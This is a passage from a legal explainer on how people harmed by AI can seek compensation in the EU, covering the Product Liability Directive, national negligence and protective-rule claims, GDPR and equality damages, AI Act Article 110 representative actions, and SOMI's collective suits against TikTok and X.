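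Article 10 contains several rebuttable presumptions that help the claimant.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | A defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
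| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Marek has a straightforward case and may not need to know anything about the AI. Heating controllers do not burn people in normal use, so he can rely on the obvious malfunction for a presumption that the product was defective. Burns and scorched furniture are typical results of overheating, so the court should also presume that the defect caused them.

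The patient with the missed tumour is more likely to need the presumption for excessively difficult cases. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. The patient would still have to persuade the court that the system was probably defective or probably caused the harm. This is easier than meeting the usual standard of proof in countries that require a high degree of probability, but it may still take an expensive expert report.

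Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith. This wording would help claimants, but a defendant could argue that it breaks the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

### How a breach of the AI Act can help

The AI Act directly helps a person claiming damages under the directive only through the presumption about mandatory safety requirements. If a company breaches a safety requirement in the Act meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to show the damage and that the defect caused it.

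Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The AI Act requires such logging for high-risk systems, so a patient injured by a high-risk medical device that had no logs could use that breach to establish the defect. Late registration of the device would be unlikely to help the patient's claim, because registration does not protect patients from injury in the same way.

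For now this help is limited, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Marek may never benefit from them, because an ordinary home heating controller is probably not high-risk. If a controller were high-risk, perhaps as a safety component of a gas boiler, the later date would apply.

Claimants can already rely on safety requirements in other laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices and general product safety. They might also rely on the AI Act's current ban on manipulative AI that causes significant harm. Someone with a psychological injury could argue that the ban is a safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries. A court might not agree, because the ban prohibits a practice rather than setting a standard for a product.

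A regulator's decision can also help a claimant. Courts must take a recall or other safety intervention into account, but under recital 34 this should not in itself create a presumption of defectiveness. A claimant with an AI Office decision against the company would still need to show that the breach concerned a relevant safety requirement.

### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. So if an update in 2028 caused Marek's controller to overheat, the company could not use the defence that the controller was safe when it left the factory.

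The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the company itself knew. AI companies will probably use this defence when a system behaves in a way nobody predicted, but the defence should fail if known testing methods would have revealed the problem. Member states can restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

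If a hacker exploited a security flaw that made the controller defective, the manufacturer would still be fully liable to Marek. However, the court could reduce or refuse his compensation if he had negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident.

Marek has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. His right to compensation also expires ten years after the controller went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless he has sued by then. A substantial modification starts a new period, but an ordinary update does not.

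### Which countries have passed the new law?

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least four have passed laws to do so. Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August. Germany's Bundestag adopted its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

| Latest known position | Member states |
|---|---|
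| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Apart from those of Germany and Austria, these positions date from August, and some have probably changed since. In August, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expected to pass their laws in the autumn. Austria published a draft in October, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

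### If the country is late

A directive binds member states, so a claimant cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If Marek lived in Vienna and Austria had not passed a law implementing the directive, an Austrian court would have to apply Austria's existing product liability law to his claim. The law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies if the product was sold there. On the figures above, he would receive €3,000 instead of €3,650.

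The court would have to interpret Austrian law in line with the directive as far as the Austrian wording allowed. For example, it might be able to treat software as a product, but it could not ignore an explicit €500 deductible. If the manufacturer were a public body, Marek might be able to rely on the directive itself.

The Austrian draft covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament passed it late but kept that date, the new law might still apply to Marek's controller.

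Otherwise he could try to recover the missing €650 from the Austrian state. The Court of Justice ruled in *Francovich* (C-6/90 and C-9/90) that a state may have to compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive. The directive must be intended to give people rights, its text must make clear what those rights are, and the failure must have caused the loss. The right to compensation for a corrupted file or a €400 cabinet appears to meet these conditions.

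Few people would sue a government over €650. The sums could be much larger for someone who lost a serious injury case because the old law lacked the new presumptions, but that person would have to show that they would probably have won with those presumptions. The European Commission can also act against states that miss the deadline. In September 2026 it sent formal notices to states that had missed the deadlines for several other directives and gave them two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Such proceedings pressure a government to pass the law, but they do not compensate claimants.

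## Suing over carelessness or a breach of the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive does not help Anna, whose job application was rejected, or a patient harmed because a hospital misused a diagnostic tool that wasn't defective. They have to sue under national negligence law, the GDPR or equality law. In some countries, they may also be able to base a claim on the company's breach of the AI Act.

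### What a negligence claim requires

Suppose hospital staff use a diagnostic tool with a scanner it doesn't support, against the instructions, and the tool misses a tumour. Under most national laws, the patient has to prove that the staff were careless, that the delay made the illness worse, and that proper use would have revealed the tumour in time.

The last point may be very hard to prove. If the hospital has since updated the tool, nobody may be able to repeat the analysis. The manufacturer may know how the tool performs on the third scanner, but it is not a party to the case. Fault can also be uncertain, because courts have had few chances to decide how closely a doctor must check an AI tool's results. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have eased some of these problems.

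A claimant who has a contract with the company should check the contract first. In Germany, for example, a company that breaks a contract generally has to prove that it was not at fault.

Countries differ on which losses can be compensated. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help Anna recover lost earnings. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code covers any kind of damage, and French courts compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size. If a French court valued the job at €20,000 and thought the employer's carelessness had deprived Anna of a 10% chance of getting it, it could award her €2,000.

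A company will find it difficult to argue that its AI, rather than the company itself, made a harmful statement. Techdirt's *germany*, a collection of posts on German cases, describes a 2026 injunction from the Regional Court of Munich against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content. The injunction ordered Google to stop but did not award damages, which would normally also require proof of fault and loss.

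### Damages for breaking a protective rule

German law may allow people to sue for damages over a breach of the AI Act. Under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or carelessly breaks a law meant to protect another person must compensate that person. The law can be an EU regulation, and the loss can be purely financial if the law is meant to prevent that kind of loss. Austria has a similar rule.

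German courts ask whether protecting individuals was at least one of the rule's purposes, and whether the rule was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of loss they suffered. A rule made for the general public does not qualify just because individuals happen to benefit from it. The courts also consider whether a damages claim would fit with the rest of liability law.

No court appears to have decided whether any duty in the AI Act meets this test. The Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights supports the claimant, because these belong to individuals. But the Act leaves enforcement to regulators, and EU lawmakers planned to deal with compensation separately. Recital 5 of the Digital Omnibus also describes the Act as protecting "public interests" in health, safety and fundamental rights.

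The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive left national law as it was, so it does not settle whether people can sue over breaches of the AI Act. The proposal itself assumed that national courts could treat breaches of certain AI Act duties as fault, though its withdrawal might suggest that EU lawmakers did not want private claims based on the Act.

The answer probably differs from one duty to another.

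| AI Act rule | For treating it as protective | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | The ban on manipulative AI refers to significant harm to a person | Some bans also protect society as a whole |
| Bias checks and human oversight (Articles 10, 14 and 26) | They aim to reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights | They form part of a system that regulators supervise |
| Technical documentation and registration (Articles 11 and 49) | They help authorities find dangerous systems | Individuals benefit only indirectly |
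| Transparency (Article 50) | It informs the person who uses a chatbot or sees a deepfake | Its purpose may not extend to that person's financial losses |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) | Some duties reduce risks to health and safety | Most protect the public at large or inform other companies and regulators |

Claims based on the Act's bans have the best prospects. According to Recital 11 of the Digital Omnibus, the new ban on AI that produces sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent is meant partly to protect "women, children, other individuals and society". A woman whose colleague used such a system to create a fake nude image of her could argue that the ban exists to protect people like her. The Omnibus leaves national remedies intact, including section 823(2). She would probably also sue over her privacy and image rights, since those claims do not depend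 on an untested reading of the Act.

Anna's case would be less certain. From December 2027, she could argue that the duties to check hiring software for bias and have people oversee it exist to protect applicants. A court could accept this and still find that the duties protect her from discrimination, not from losing a salary. She would also have to show that the employer or software company was at fault, and that she would have got the job if it had complied with its duties.

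### The diesel car judgment

In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21), decided in March 2023, the Court of Justice considered a diesel car with software that allegedly made its emissions controls less effective in certain conditions. The Court held that the EU vehicle-approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the public, and that member states must give a buyer a right to compensation from the manufacturer for damage caused by an illegal defeat device. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had previously held that the rules did not protect buyers' financial interests in such cases.

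In June 2023, the Federal Court of Justice accordingly allowed damages under section 823(2) even where the manufacturer had only been careless. It set them at 5% to 15% of the purchase price, so a buyer who paid €30,000 could receive €1,500 to €4,500.

The judgment helps people harmed by AI because the vehicle rules, like the AI Act, set technical requirements that public authorities enforce and contained no damages clause. The AI Act also refers to individuals' rights more often than rules on car emissions do.

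However, the Court relied heavily on the certificate of conformity, which the manufacturer gives the buyer to confirm that the car meets EU requirements. Under Article 47 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system keeps a similar declaration for the authorities. Anna would never receive it, and she did not buy the software. To help her, the Court would have to extend its reasoning from buyers to people affected by someone else's product.

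Other judgments suggest that this is far from certain. In *Ministre de la Transition écologique* (C-61/21), the Court held that EU air-quality directives did not entitle individuals to compensation from the state, even though the directives protect human health. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), about defective breast implants, it held that national law governed the liability of the body that had inspected the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later held that the inspection rules were protective under section 823(2). So a German court could allow damages for a breach of the AI Act even if EU law did not require it to.

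In that situation, German law would grant the right to damages, and the AI Act would only supply the rule that the company broke. People in other countries might have no equivalent claim. But if the Court of Justice extended its *Mercedes-Benz Group* ruling to the AI Act, EU law would require every member state to provide compensation. The popular claim that the Act lets people sue would then be largely true for the duties the ruling covered, even though the Act has no damages clause.

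### Compensation under the GDPR

For now, Anna has a clearer right to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR. She must show that the employer infringed the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the infringement caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness, because the employer is liable unless it proves it was in no way responsible.

She could argue that the employer broke Article 22 because nobody read her application. The article allows decisions based solely on automated processing only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and the employer would probably struggle to show that it could not have used another method.

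German courts disagree about who makes an automated decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) describes a ruling that the company receiving the score makes the decision. The court also refused to order disclosure of the exact weighting. It departed from two Dresden judgments that are now before the Federal Court of Justice. The outcome could matter if Anna sued the software company, but her claim against the employer is simpler because the employer rejected her.

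A breach by itself does not entitle her to money. OLG München (2025), an order of the Munich Higher Regional Court, applied this rule to a claimant who objected to data being shared for credit checks. The court thought the sharing was lawful but added that the claimant had suffered no damage even if it had been unlawful.

Proving damage has become easier in some cases. According to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in November 2025 that merely losing control of personal data counts as non-material damage. The case concerned users of a music streaming service whose data had appeared on the darknet. IHK Saarland (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Dresden Higher Regional Court allowed compensation for Meta's tracking of people on other companies' websites. Users did not have to prove psychological harm or show that they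 had visited a website that passed their data to Meta.

These judgments may not help Anna much, because she gave her application to the employer voluntarily and nobody leaked it. She would do better to rely on *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), in which a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves those feelings and that the infringement caused them.

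The sum might still be small. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, the Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough for loss of control over the data alone. Anna could also claim lost wages, but only if she proved that a lawful procedure would have got her the job. With 399 other applicants, she probably couldn't prove that unless she was clearly the best candidate.

### Compensation for discrimination

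Equality law may help Anna more if the software disadvantaged her because of a protected characteristic. EU directives prohibit discrimination in recruitment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

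Suppose 300 men and 100 women applied for the job, and the software put 36 men and 4 women in the top 40, which is 12% of the men but only 4% of the women. If the software had marked people down for gaps in employment, and women more often had gaps because they had cared for children, Anna might have enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the criterion or otherwise disprove discrimination. It could not defend itself by saying that another company had written the software.

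Anna will not normally know these figures. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held that the equality directives give a rejected applicant no right to see information about the successful candidate, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to give any information. So she should still ask the employer, and use the GDPR to request an explanation.

In Germany, she could claim compensation for the discrimination itself, even if she would not have got the job without it, up to three months' salary (€10,500 for a job paying €3,500 a month). If she would have got the job, the limit does not apply and she could also claim for financial loss. She normally has only two months after the rejection to make a written claim, and three months after that to sue, so she could miss the deadline if she waits for a regulator to answer her complaint.

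### What Article 110 adds

Few people would sue alone over €100, but in a representative action, an approved organisation called a qualified entity can sue for a group of consumers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) requires every member state to offer this procedure for breaches of the EU laws listed in its Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 110* reproduces the AI Act provision that adds the Act to this list as point 68. That provision has applied since 27 July 2026, under the amended Article 113.

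The directive tells member states to let qualified entities seek compensation, but it does not itself create a right to damages. Article 9(1) provides for compensation and other remedies only "as available under Union or national law", and Article 2(2) adds that the directive does not affect the rules that establish those remedies. If no consumer in the group has a right to compensation under other law, a qualified entity cannot obtain it for them.

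Unlike the AI Act, some other laws on the list give consumers such rights. Article 82 of the GDPR does, and Article 11a of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive entitles consumers to remedies that include compensation. The Bavarian judgment *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (BayObLG, 2026) held that representative actions can in principle be used for claims under Article 11a, although the consumer organisation lost that case.

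Article 110 is more useful for stopping a breach. Under Article 8(3) of the directive, an organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer suffered loss or that the company was careless, and consumers do not have to sign up. If a shopping app used banned manipulative techniques, a consumer organisation could ask a court to order the app to stop using them without identifying anyone who was harmed.

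Companies may argue that only regulators should enforce the AI Act. In March 2026, the Bamberg Higher Regional Court rejected a similar argument about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It held that public supervision did not prevent a consumer association from seeking an injunction (OLG Bamberg, *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen*, 2026). TikTok had to make it easier for users to turn off personalised video selection, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*.

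The directive covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone manipulated by a shopping app is a consumer, but Anna probably isn't when she applies for a job. She could instead authorise a non-profit organisation to bring her GDPR claim under Article 80, if her country's law allows such organisations to seek compensation.

### SOMI against TikTok and X

The Dutch foundation SOMI, a qualified entity, tried to use the AI Act in court soon after the Act's first bans took effect. On 5 February 2025, SOMI's lawyers announced four actions in Germany against TikTok and X. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025) cites the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and German law. It alleges that TikTok's addictive design and use of intimate personal data broke the AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative systems.

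SOMI wanted the companies to stop profiling people with sensitive data, protect children better and act against disinformation. It also asked for money.

| Company | Amount per user | Estimated users in Germany | Total if every user received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | €500 to €2,000 | 20 million | €10 billion to €40 billion |
| X | €750 to €1,000 | 11 million | €8.25 billion to €11 billion |

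The actual totals would be much lower, because users in Germany have to register to share in any compensation. Article 110 did not yet apply when SOMI announced the actions, but this did not necessarily prevent them, since Germany's law on collective actions covers consumer claims generally.

The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed the damages action against X on 30 April 2026. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains that SOMI had claimed at least €750 per user for two alleged breaches of the GDPR. One was X's tracking of users to personalise content and advertising. The other was a software bug that allegedly let people link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses.

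German law allows a collective damages action only if the consumers' claims are essentially similar. A court first decides the common questions, and an administrator then pays registered consumers who provide the required proof. The administrator cannot assess how badly each person suffered. The Berlin court thought this assessment was necessary because the harm depended on how long users had lost control of their data, how sensitive it was, whether anyone had misused it and whether the users had already made it public, among other things. The court refused to base the award on an average user or to give everyone a minimum sum.

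SOMI may succeed on appeal. If loss of control over personal data is damage in itself, every user whose data leaked has suffered at least that, and a modest uniform payment may be reasonable. But the Berlin court may be right that the amount still varies too much from person to person. The Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 25 February 2027 (Schebitz 2026, *BGH prüft Abhilfeklage gegen X wegen Datenschutzverstößen*).

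The Berlin court does not appear to have ruled on the AI Act. Gibson Dunn describes only GDPR claims, as does Schebitz's account of the appeal, and the court dismissed the action without deciding whether X had broken the law. The judgment is therefore evidence that collective claims for damages are hard to bring in Germany, even under a law that expressly provides for damages.

SOMI has done better in the Netherlands, where members of a group are generally included unless they opt out. SOMI (2026) announced on 22 October that the Amsterdam District Court had allowed its damages action against X to proceed and would appoint SOMI to represent the users. The three groups of claims concern data breaches, targeted advertising and the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. In a separate case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed SOMI's standing to sue TikTok, according to MLex's *TikTok privacy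 case advances as Dutch court backs SOMI foundation*. Users can claim together for distress and loss of control over their data, according to MLex's *TikTok ruling expands path for privacy collective claims in the Netherlands*.

No outcome of the German actions against TikTok appears to have been published by early December 2026. These actions matter most for the AI Act because SOMI's lawyers linked the Act's ban on manipulative systems directly to TikTok's design. If a court agreed that TikTok had broken the ban, it could order the company to stop. The court would still need a basis in other law to award damages for that breach, and might have to decide whether the ban is a protective rule under section 823(2).
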